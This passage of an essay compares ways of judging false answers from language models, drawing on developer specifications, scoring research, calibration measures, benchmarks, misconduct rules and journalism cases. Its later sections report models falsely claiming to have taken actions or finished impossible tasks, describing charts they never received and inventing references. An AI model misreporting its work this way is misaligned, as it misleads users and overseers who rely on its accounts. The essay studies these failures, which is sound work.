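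Repeating the archive's misprint would comply with this rule, because the system believes the date. Inventing a date would break it, even if the system had no contrary belief and the date turned out to be right. Askell and colleagues add that Claude should be calibrated, acknowledging when relevant that it doesn't know something and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. Their section on honesty does not specifically mention invented facts, but the two rules forbid C and D and allow A and B.

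The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has two rules that apply to false statements. "Do not lie" covers "intentionally untrue statements" and the deliberate withholding of important information. An honest mistake is not intentional, and a fabrication probably isn't either, since a system with no idea of a date does not know that "14 May 1931" is untrue. Fabrications therefore fall mostly under the other rule, "Express uncertainty".

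OpenAI illustrates that rule with MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may have memorised it, and OpenAI accepts an answer from memory. For the hash of "gremlin", which the model has not memorised, OpenAI wants the model to say that it is not sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash prefaced by "I believe" is a violation, and giving one without qualification is worse. Stating that exactly 127 species of large animal died out in the last ice age is also a violation, because the estimates support only "over 100" or a range.

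These examples distinguish recall from invention, but the general ranking that accompanies them does not. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. D would rank first, B would rank below giving no answer, and A and C would share last place. However, a system cannot know in advance which outcome it will get. An invented date is almost certain to be wrong, so the ranking still favors giving no answer over inventing one.

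"Do not lie" is also a firmer rule than "Express uncertainty", which covers most inventions. The first has user-level authority, while the second is a guideline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, whereas context alone can shift a guideline. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

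Neither company claims that its models always comply. OpenAI describes its document as a target, and Askell and colleagues accept that Claude's behavior may not match their ideals.

### Can a system be dishonest without a belief?

MASK may not count C or D as a lie, because a system that invents a date may have no belief for its answer to contradict. Friedl and colleagues' definition has a different problem. If the system considers every day in a ten-year period equally likely, they all tie for its best guess, so it could state any of them as fact and still count as honest.

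Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on how one interprets the question. They read "When did the bridge open?" as a request for a best guess. If it instead means "Is there a date that you believe to be correct?", they would have to define honesty differently, and the honest answer in C and D would be no.

Supporters of the belief view can reply that asserting something without believing it is itself a breach of honesty. The reply turns on the difference between two rules:

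| Rule | Formula | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Never state what you disbelieve | states(S) ⟹ not believes(not-S) | Comply |
| State only what you believe | states(S) ⟹ believes(S) | Break the rule |

Ren and colleagues in effect score models by the weaker rule. Askell and colleagues adopt the stronger one, as do Evans and colleagues in their definition of honesty. The stronger rule fits what listeners take from an assertion. Someone who says flatly that a bridge opened on 14 May 1932 implies that they have some reason to think so, and a user who plans an anniversary around the date relies on that implication. In D, the implication is false although the invented date happens to be right, so the answer breaks the stronger rule even though it would pass a test of truth.

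The stronger rule still puts C and D in the same category as a lie, although a system that is indifferent to the date has a different fault from one that hides it. An evaluator could record claims that contradict a belief and claims made without one as separate kinds of breach. MASK already marks the examples without a belief separately, so it would only have to stop counting a specific claim on such an example in the model's favour.

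The belief view is harder to apply when a system wrongly takes itself to know something, as Claude 3.5 Haiku perhaps did when it stated that Michael Batkin plays chess. This could be an assertion without belief, or a sincere mistake by the model about its own knowledge. If it is a sincere mistake, someone who holds the belief view would excuse the answer, and might have to excuse many ordinary fabrications too.

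A belief can also be sincere but groundless. Clifford's shipowner had talked himself into believing his ship was safe, and the suspicious referee was sure of the bribes. Both comply with the stronger rule, but under the definition used for the bridge, neither made an honest error unless he had real grounds for his belief.

Finally, belief comes in degrees, but both rules treat it as something a system either has or lacks. A referee who is 51% sure that a player is offside and one who is 99% sure both give their best guess when they say "offside". By Friedl and colleagues' definition they are equally honest, but anyone relying on the call would want to know how sure the referee was.

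## The view that the stated confidence is what counts

If stated confidence is what counts, an error becomes a fault when the system sounds surer than it is. The referee who is 51% sure commits this fault if he calls "offside" as firmly as the one who is 99% sure. A wrong answer that the system labels as a guess is acceptable, because the listener knows to check it. In Answer B, the system gives the wrong year for the bridge but says that the year is an inference, so it behaves well by this standard.

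Supporters of this view need a measure of how sure a language model is, such as how often it repeats an answer when asked again, and a way to compare that with how sure it sounds. They don't have to settle whether the model has beliefs.

### Why models guess at birthdays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. The researchers, who work at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, blame such guesses on how developers train and test models. They published a revised version of their argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

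In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate an enormous amount of text. It can pick up falsehoods from that text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that it would make errors even if every sentence in the text were true. A model could avoid errors by always saying "I don't know" or by reciting its training text word for word. But pretraining rewards imitating language in general, and a model that did either of these things would imitate it poorly.

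The proof compares writing a sentence with the simpler task of judging whether a sentence is valid. Half the sentences to be judged come from the error-free training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task if researchers count a sentence as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

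error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid sentences ÷ possible errors) − δ.

The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the sentences above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The fraction is also small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

Suppose the training text always answers birthday questions with a date, but a particular person's birthday never appears in it. The model then can't tell the right date from the others, so it is wrong about half the time when judging whether a date is correct and almost always wrong when writing one. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, so a good model judges spelling well and rarely misspells a word.

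Kalai and colleagues also show that, for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which all appear many times. The result builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

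This second result assumes a simplified setting and does not explain every fabrication. Books and articles usually appear in many places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Why tests reward guessing

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it has never seen a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to teach this, because most tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none. The researchers compare this to an exam in which an unsure student writes "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

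On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. But o4-mini also got slightly more questions right, so a developer who compared only accuracy would choose the model that misinforms people more.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors, as some human exams do. The examiner picks a threshold *t*, the confidence above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth on average

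*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The average score from answering is positive when the probability of being right, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*, and negative when it is less. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3. A model that is 60% sure should decline, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 60% | Average score at 80% | Average score for a random birthday |
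|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | −2.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | −8.97 |

The top row is ordinary right-or-wrong marking, which makes even a random guess at the birthday worthwhile. The second row matches the "net score" in the system card, the report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6.

Penalties for errors are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, without losing points in either case.

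They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple remedy for false answers, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and declines if they disagree. Under ordinary marking, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%. With open rubrics, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty, though at a penalty of zero they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

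Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by declining every question. This is direct evidence of overconfidence, although the models are now about a year old.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how serious an error would be for them. Their scoring also has only three categories: right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Answer B could lose three points for its wrong year, the same as C for its invented date, although only B warned the user. The researchers would like tests to account for phrases such as "I would guess", but the penalty rule on its own affects only whether a model answers, not how sure it sounds when it does.

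### Three measures of confidence

Researchers can judge how sure a model sounds by having it attach a percentage to each answer. Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. The first gives 60% every time. The second gives 80% for five answers, four of them right, and 40% for the other five, two of them right. The third gives 95% for each of its right answers and 85% for each of its wrong ones.

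Researchers commonly use three measures to compare such models:

- **Expected calibration error** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group and give larger groups more weight. Zero is best.
- **The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better.
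- **AUROC** is the chance that a right answer picked at random has higher confidence than a wrong one picked at random, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% or 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% or 85% | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

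The first model is perfectly calibrated because it is right 60% of the time when it says 60%, but its percentages don't show which four answers are wrong. The third model is badly calibrated because its stated confidence in its wrong answers is far too high, yet a user who noticed the pattern could identify them all. Calibration and discrimination are therefore separate abilities, and a developer who reports only calibration may have a model whose confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

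The second model is more realistic. Its six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the lower in two, and the other ten are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. If this model withheld its 40% answers, it would avoid three of its four errors but lose two of its six right answers.

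### The cost of declining to answer

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that real models face this trade-off on a large scale. They consider how models without search tools answer short factual questions that have clear answers, often about obscure subjects. They think models have become more accurate on such questions mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they lack.

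They support this with AUROC figures from earlier research, which usually fall between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions across many methods and models. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Both models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current models.

Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers, or about 390 of the 750 it would get right out of 1,000 questions. It still lost about 28% of its right answers at an AUROC of 0.85, and the loss fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

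Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is, which the penalty rule can express. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model that answers all 1,000 questions scores 750 − 3 × 250 = 0. The cautious version has 360 right answers and at most 50 wrong ones, so it scores at least 210. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, answering everything scores 500, while the cautious version can't score more than 360. A medical service might reasonably want the cautious version, and a pub quiz app the one that answers everything.

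The simulation also helps explain an apparent disagreement. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. Yona and colleagues agree that abstaining could prevent hallucinations, but they think developers often let models answer anyway because abstaining would also lose right answers.

### Faithful uncertainty and honest mistakes

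Yona and colleagues suggest that the model should give uncertain answers but mark them as uncertain. They define a hallucination as a confident error, meaning incorrect information given without appropriate qualification. Under this definition, a wrong answer with a suitable hedge is a hypothesis for the user to check.

Their standard is "faithful uncertainty", in which the confidence a model expresses matches its internal confidence, which they define by consistency. A model that says "I am confident" should be likely to give the same answer if asked again, and one that says "I am uncertain" should be likely to give a conflicting answer.

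Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. To avoid the 40 errors by abstaining, it would have to withhold all 100 answers, including the 60 right ones. Under faithful uncertainty, it gives all 100 and marks each as uncertain. It can't add the same hedge to everything it outputs, because users would learn as little as they do from the model that always reports 60%.

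Yona and colleagues consider this goal more realistic than eliminating errors. To hedge faithfully, a model only has to detect its own confidence, while to eliminate errors it has to determine whether its answers are true. They report that current models fall far short of the standard, but that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, express their confidence better than others even where they hallucinate more. If so, a model can improve at reporting its uncertainty without becoming more accurate.

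Some errors would remain even with perfect hedging, because a model can be confident and wrong. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can fix them. Their usage is slightly inconsistent, since elsewhere in the paper they still call a confident error a hallucination, though "a faithful one". Their term is also broader than honest error as defined for the bridge. A model makes an honest mistake in their sense if it consistently gives the same wrong answer and sounds sure of it, whether or not it has any grounds for the answer.

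Search tools make this kind of self-awareness more useful, according to Yona and colleagues. A model that can't tell when it is uncertain can't judge when to search or weigh a web page against what it has already learned. In case A, a system that was sure of 1932 from its training could have questioned the archive page, while one that had never seen the date would have had nothing to compare the misprint with.

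This view is also difficult to put into practice. A model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name, without detecting how confident it is. Developers also can't rely on a fixed set of examples to teach hedging, because the model may learn a fact that the examples still mark as unknown. And a model can be uncertain because the question is ambiguous or because it doesn't recall a fact. The user needs to know which, and a single percentage would leave that out.

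### Should models hedge more?

One objection is that work on hedging could divert effort from making models more knowledgeable. Yona and colleagues reply that developers already have strong reasons to add knowledge, and that a more knowledgeable model will still have limits to communicate. The reply is convincing up to a point, but hedging doesn't help a user who needs the actual date.

Critics may also say that users prefer decisive answers and would find constant hedging irritating. Yona and colleagues reply that they are not asking for caution in creative writing, and that a hedge can apply to only part of an answer. For example, a model could flag one date or one line of code in a long answer and state the rest plainly. They do not test how users react to this, and their reply may not reassure a developer who loses customers to a more assertive rival.

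The most serious objection is that models may already contain the information needed to separate true answers from false ones, and that better probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations) might find it. The 52% loss would then reflect today's methods and would shrink as they improve. Yona and colleagues think the search is worthwhile but doubt that a single internal signal of truth covers every obscure fact. Their evidence is the current AUROC figures, which can't rule out a better method. Faithful uncertainty would be useful in the meantime, and a developer who adopted it could still use a better probe later.

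### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* combines restraint and calibration in one score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ). The researchers wrote 3,000 questions that a model should usually be unable to answer, 750 of each of four kinds:

- questions about people, places and other things that the researchers invented;
- questions about events after the model's training data ends;
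- questions about true but very obscure facts;
- questions about a document from which the researchers have removed the answer.

A program sorts each response into one of four groups: abstentions, hedged answers, unhedged right answers and unhedged wrong answers. In a separate message, the researchers ask the model for its confidence from 0 to 100. They then calculate three scores, where *N* is the number of responses:

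EHQ₁ = (abstentions + hedged answers) ÷ *N*

EHQ₂ = 1 − (unhedged wrong answers ÷ *N*)

EHQ₃ = 1 − expected calibration error, for unhedged answers only

EHQ = 0.30 × EHQ₁ + 0.45 × EHQ₂ + 0.25 × EHQ₃

The first score measures restraint, and the second measures how well the model avoids unhedged wrong answers. They differ only by the share of unhedged right answers, which is small on this test, so the two scores almost always move together. The weights reflect the researchers' judgement that an unhedged wrong answer is the worst outcome.

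In August 2026 they ran the test on 14 models, with search tools and step-by-step reasoning turned off. The models' totals ranged from 0.31 to 0.81.

| Model | EHQ₁ | EHQ₂ | EHQ₃ | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The two Claude models have almost the same total but behave differently. Claude 4.5 Haiku held back more often, but when it answered without hedging, its stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. Users might prefer Claude 5 Sonnet if they can check its answers, and the more cautious Claude 4.5 Haiku otherwise.

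The researchers also checked whether low scores came from poor reading. They put the missing answers back into some of the documents and asked 259 of the questions again. The models got 99.2% right overall, and GPT-5.4-mini got all of them right, so poor reading doesn't explain its low EHQ.

How well a model held back from answering in one situation did not predict how well it did so in another. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on the invented people and places but first on the documents with missing answers, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on the invented people and places and eleventh on the documents. With 14 models, the researchers can't establish that the two abilities are independent. Still, a company that wants a model to admit when a contract lacks a clause should test it on contracts.

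The exact scores are less reliable than the broad ranking. Two people independently sorted 560 of the responses and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The program's kappa with the final human labels was only 0.41, partly because it was poor at recognising hedges. It underestimated restraint by about 0.14 on average. When the researchers recalculated the scores for this sample using the human labels, the four Claude models still took the top four places, but in a different order.

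EHQ₃ also uses a percentage that the model gives only when asked a further question. A user who reads "The bridge opened on 14 May 1931" doesn't see that the model would have put its confidence at 20%. A model can therefore do well on calibration while its answers mislead people who rely on the wording.

### What AA-Omniscience counts as a hallucination

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test of whether models answer when they should decline. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In October 2026, the company released an updated version of the test with the easiest questions removed.

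Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It is easy to mistake this for the share of the model's answers that are wrong. A model that got 95 of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the other five would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

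The benchmark also has a net score from −100 to 100, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. In the autumn 2026 results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the other figures in the table follow from these.

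| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon was much more likely to leave a question unanswered. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Such low rates suggest that a leading model can now hold back most of its wrong answers on this test. It could also be holding back many right answers, since these scores don't show how many of the unanswered questions Gemini 4 Carbon would have got right.

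The net score penalizes wrong answers as much as the second row of the table for Kalai and colleagues' rule does, so it favors answering when confidence is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues also wanted such scoring in the headline results that developers compete on, and this has partly happened. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience accuracy 10% of the weight in its main index and the absence of hallucination 5%. That still gives twice as much weight to accuracy, which rewards guessing.

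AA-Omniscience has the same limitation as the penalty rule, because its categories record whether an answer was right but not how sure the model sounded. It also can't distinguish a model that invented an answer from one that learned a false answer from a reliable-looking source.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on questions the public might ask. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* explains that the charity puts the same questions to leading models every day and scores the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty, so a wrong answer with a warning can score better than a wrong answer without one.

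Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) gives the first results, covering 22 questions over ten weeks on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

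A chatbot that states last year's benefit rate, unlike one that invents a birthday, has grounds for its answer, because the figure was once correct. Its mistake is to sound sure that the figure still applies. A short warning, such as "this was the rate in 2025", would make the answer true. The confidence view handles such cases well, and they may be more common in everyday use than outright fabrication.

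### The hedged invention and the confident mistake

The confidence view also handles answer D better than a test of truth does. The system overstated its confidence, even though the date happened to be right. An evaluator can see this only by comparing the answer's wording with the system's internal confidence. Kalai and colleagues' rule scores only the result, so it would give D full marks.

The table compares the two methods, using a threshold of 0.75. It adds answer F, "I'm not certain, but it may have been 14 May 1931", from a system that has no information about the date.

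| Answer | Score under the penalty rule | Does the wording match the system's confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** Repeats the misprint | −3 | Yes, if it is sure of the page |
| **B.** Labels its inference | −3, if the hedge doesn't count as abstaining | Yes |
| **C.** Invents a date | −3 | No, unless it would give the same date every time |
| **D.** Invents the right date | 1 | No, unless it would give the same date every time |
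| **E.** Reads 1932, says 1931 | −3 | Yes, if it would say 1931 every time |
| **F.** Invents a date and hedges | −3, if the hedge doesn't count as abstaining | Yes, roughly |

F is the main problem for the view. The system made up the date exactly as it did in C, but on this view the hedge makes the answer acceptable. The EHQ would even reward it. If a model is asked about an institute that the researchers invented and replies that it was "probably founded in 1931", the scoring rules count this as restraint.

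A supporter could reply that F isn't hedged enough. A random day has very little chance of being right, and "it may have been" suggests far better odds. If the system said that the date was almost certainly wrong, nobody would rely on it. This reply works for dates, but less well when there are few possible answers. A system that knows nothing about a bridge could say "I think it's a suspension bridge, but I'm only about 50% sure", and a user might reasonably assume that something had led it to mention suspension bridges.

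Detail can mislead in the same way. People who say "I think it was 14 May" usually have a faint memory of the day, and those who remember nothing tend to say "sometime in the thirties". So even a hedged exact date implies that the speaker has some grounds for it. The user can tell from the hedge that the date needs checking, but not that the system made it up.

A raises the opposite problem, because the system had good reason to sound sure but loses as many points under the penalty rule as the system that invented its date. Supporters can answer that the rule is meant to assess many answers together. If archive pages of that kind are right 99% of the time, a system that relies on them earns an average of 0.99 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.96 points per answer, so the occasional misprint barely lowers its score. That is a sound way to choose between systems, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide whether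 a system did anything wrong in giving one particular wrong answer.

Faithful uncertainty does better with A, since it would count the answer as an honest mistake. But it would also excuse C if the system had somehow settled on "14 May 1931" and gave that date every time. It would excuse the suspicious referee too, because his words matched his confidence. To find fault with him, an evaluator would have to ask what evidence he had for the bribes.

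## The view that the evidence behind the claim is what counts

If the suspicious referee had no evidence of bribery, most people would blame him for the call, however sincere he was. Similarly, when a published claim turns out to be false, editors and research-integrity officials ask what evidence its author had. They treat misreading real data as a mistake, but they consider making up a result without data a different kind of wrong.

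An evaluator who applied this test to the bridge answers would excuse A and B but fail the other four, even though D happened to be right and F was hedged.

### The US rule on research misconduct

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds a large share of American biomedical research. Universities and other recipients of this money must follow HHS's rule on research misconduct. The current version, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), applies to allegations they have received since January 2026.

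The HHS rule defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification is manipulating materials or equipment, or changing or omitting real data, so that the record misrepresents the research. The rule expressly excludes honest error and differences of opinion.

To make a finding against a researcher, the university or HHS has to show that the researcher departed significantly from the accepted practices of the field and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A researcher is reckless if they go ahead "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which means the allegation must be more likely true than not.

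The accuser must prove misconduct. Researchers must prove any defence they raise, but whoever decides the case must give due weight to credible evidence of honest error when judging whether the accuser has met the burden of proof. If researchers claim to have the records behind a result but refuse to hand them over, the refusal counts as evidence against them, as does destroying records on purpose after learning of the allegation. Neither provision makes a missing notebook proof of misconduct by itself.

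Suppose a paper reports blood tests on 40 patients, and the results are wrong. If the laboratory's files show 40 samples and a badly calibrated machine, the researcher probably made an honest error. If there were never any samples, the results are fabricated, and would be even if a later study had confirmed them.

HHS proposed to define honest error as "a mistake made in good faith", according to Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*, a law firm's summary of the changes. It dropped the definition after commenters called it unnecessary. Universities therefore have a precise definition of fabrication but not of honest error, which they have to recognise case by case.

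The rule also requires a guilty state of mind, so it does not depend only on the evidence behind a claim. This rarely causes difficulty with people, since someone who reports 40 samples that never existed almost certainly knows it. A language model might report the same 40 samples without anything that amounts to knowing that they never existed. Missing data would then show that the model had fabricated them, but not that it was guilty of misconduct. Anyone who applies the evidence view to AI therefore has to ask whether the data exist without asking whether the model is guilty.

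### Corrections and retractions

Journals have a different job, which is to tell readers whether they can rely on a paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, recommends considering a retraction when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether because of major error or fabrication. If only a small part of an otherwise reliable paper is wrong, a correction is usually enough. If the evidence is inconclusive, editors can publish an expression of concern. COPE says the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, not to punish authors.

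A retraction therefore does not accuse anyone. The editor asks whether the findings are reliable, much as Evans and colleagues would, while the university asks whether there were any data. They can reach different conclusions about the same paper without either being wrong, so the reason given in a retraction notice matters a great deal to the authors and to anyone deciding whether to trust their other papers.

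Some notices leave the reason unclear. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte replaced a report it had written for the Australian government. According to the accompanying note, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, the new version corrects citations and reference list entries that "contained errors", and the changes do not affect the findings. A reader cannot tell from this wording whether someone mistyped a real reference or cited a work that never existed.

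### Reporting errors and the Jayson Blair case

The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells reporters in its *Code of Ethics* to verify information before releasing it, use original sources whenever possible, correct mistakes promptly and prominently, and never deliberately distort facts. The New York Times has a policy of correcting its errors, "large and small", but under its ethics handbook it will not tolerate staff who "knowingly or recklessly" provide false information. This is close to the state of mind that HHS requires.

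In December 2011 the Times published an article by Amy Harmon about a young autistic couple. The woman had told Harmon that she cheered herself up by picturing a character from the cartoon *My Little Pony*, and the article named the wrong pony. The Times printed a correction a few days later. The woman existed, Harmon had interviewed her, and she had described a pony, so nobody had reason to doubt the rest of the article.

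Jayson Blair, another Times reporter, resigned in May 2003 after a Texas newspaper complained that he had copied its work. His colleagues then investigated his articles by interviewing people he had written about and checking his travel and telephone records. They found problems in at least 36 of the 73 articles he had written since he began receiving national assignments the previous October. He had often claimed to be reporting from distant towns while he was in New York. One article described a soldier's father choking up on a West Virginia porch that overlooked tobacco fields and cattle pastures, but the porch had no such view.

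Some of what Blair wrote was true. He had copied details about a missing soldier's mother from the Texas newspaper, whose reporter had visited her. His colleagues had to find out whether he had made the trip himself, because he had presented those details as things he had seen, and confirming them could not clear him.

The same check works on text that a machine may have written. In June 2026 Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote in Techdirt that a website called News-USA Today had quoted at least five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. An editor could have discovered this by looking for their names on the EFF's staff list, without considering whether the quotations were plausible.

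### Claims to have read a file or run code

An AI system can leave a much better record than a reporter's notebook. When a model opens a file, searches the web or runs code, the software around it can log each request and its result. If the model claims to have read a contract or run tests, an evaluator can look for the matching entry. The evaluator also has to check that the request succeeded and that the result agrees with what the model reported. The log has to come from the surrounding software, since a model that invents a test result could also write a false account of the test.

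OpenAI has used a similar method to test its own models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's earlier o3 model sometimes falsely claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks. In one test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. The model should have said that it had no image. A model that described the chart anyway had nothing to base its answer on, even if it guessed correctly.

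OpenAI ran two further tests, one with browsing tools that did not work and one with an impossible coding task. It counted responses as deceptive if they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Charts with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an unresolvable obstacle | 47% | 17% |

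An evaluator who takes the evidence view needs to show only that the model answered as if there were an image when there was none. The evaluator does not need to find the motive that OpenAI's word "deceptive" suggests.

The improvement is large, but it may not carry over fully to other situations. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Like the test, those tasks involved missing inputs, broken tools and obstructed coding jobs. AbstentionBench, a test from outside researchers, covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, and the share correctly declined rose only from 44% for o3 to 53% for gpt-5-thinking.

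The problem continues in 2026. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (2026), an essay that Pascal Hetzscholdt published and credited to Claude, explains how it arises in ordinary use. An upload can fail without warning, or a scanned document may contain no readable text, and the model then writes a summary based on the filename and the user's question. The essay also reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples in an outside test. That figure is second-hand and comes from a different test than the one OpenAI used in 2025, so it does not show that the models have become worse.

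One remedy in the essay is for the software to report what the model received. A user who sees "0 pages read" above a confident summary does not need to investigate further. This would be relatively easy, because the software already has the information, but it would not catch a model that received all 60 pages and misreported them.

### References to works that do not exist

Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that do not exist, and scientists have likewise cited papers that do not exist. To check a reference, an evaluator must search the published literature, which takes more work than reading a log. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues did this for 24,518 responses in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models without web search to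 supply it in full.

Their program searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for each title. If it found a title at least 90% similar, a person checked that it belonged to the same paper. The researchers also checked whether the PubMed number or digital object identifier the model had given led to the same paper. They then sorted the responses into four groups.

| Result | What the researchers found | Share of responses |
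|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | A real paper and an identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | A real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | No matching paper in any index | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 1.7% |

The overall fabrication rate depends heavily on which models the researchers included, since some were small or several years old. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Mistral's Ministral 3B. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. The rate among the five models first released in 2026 was 35.3%.

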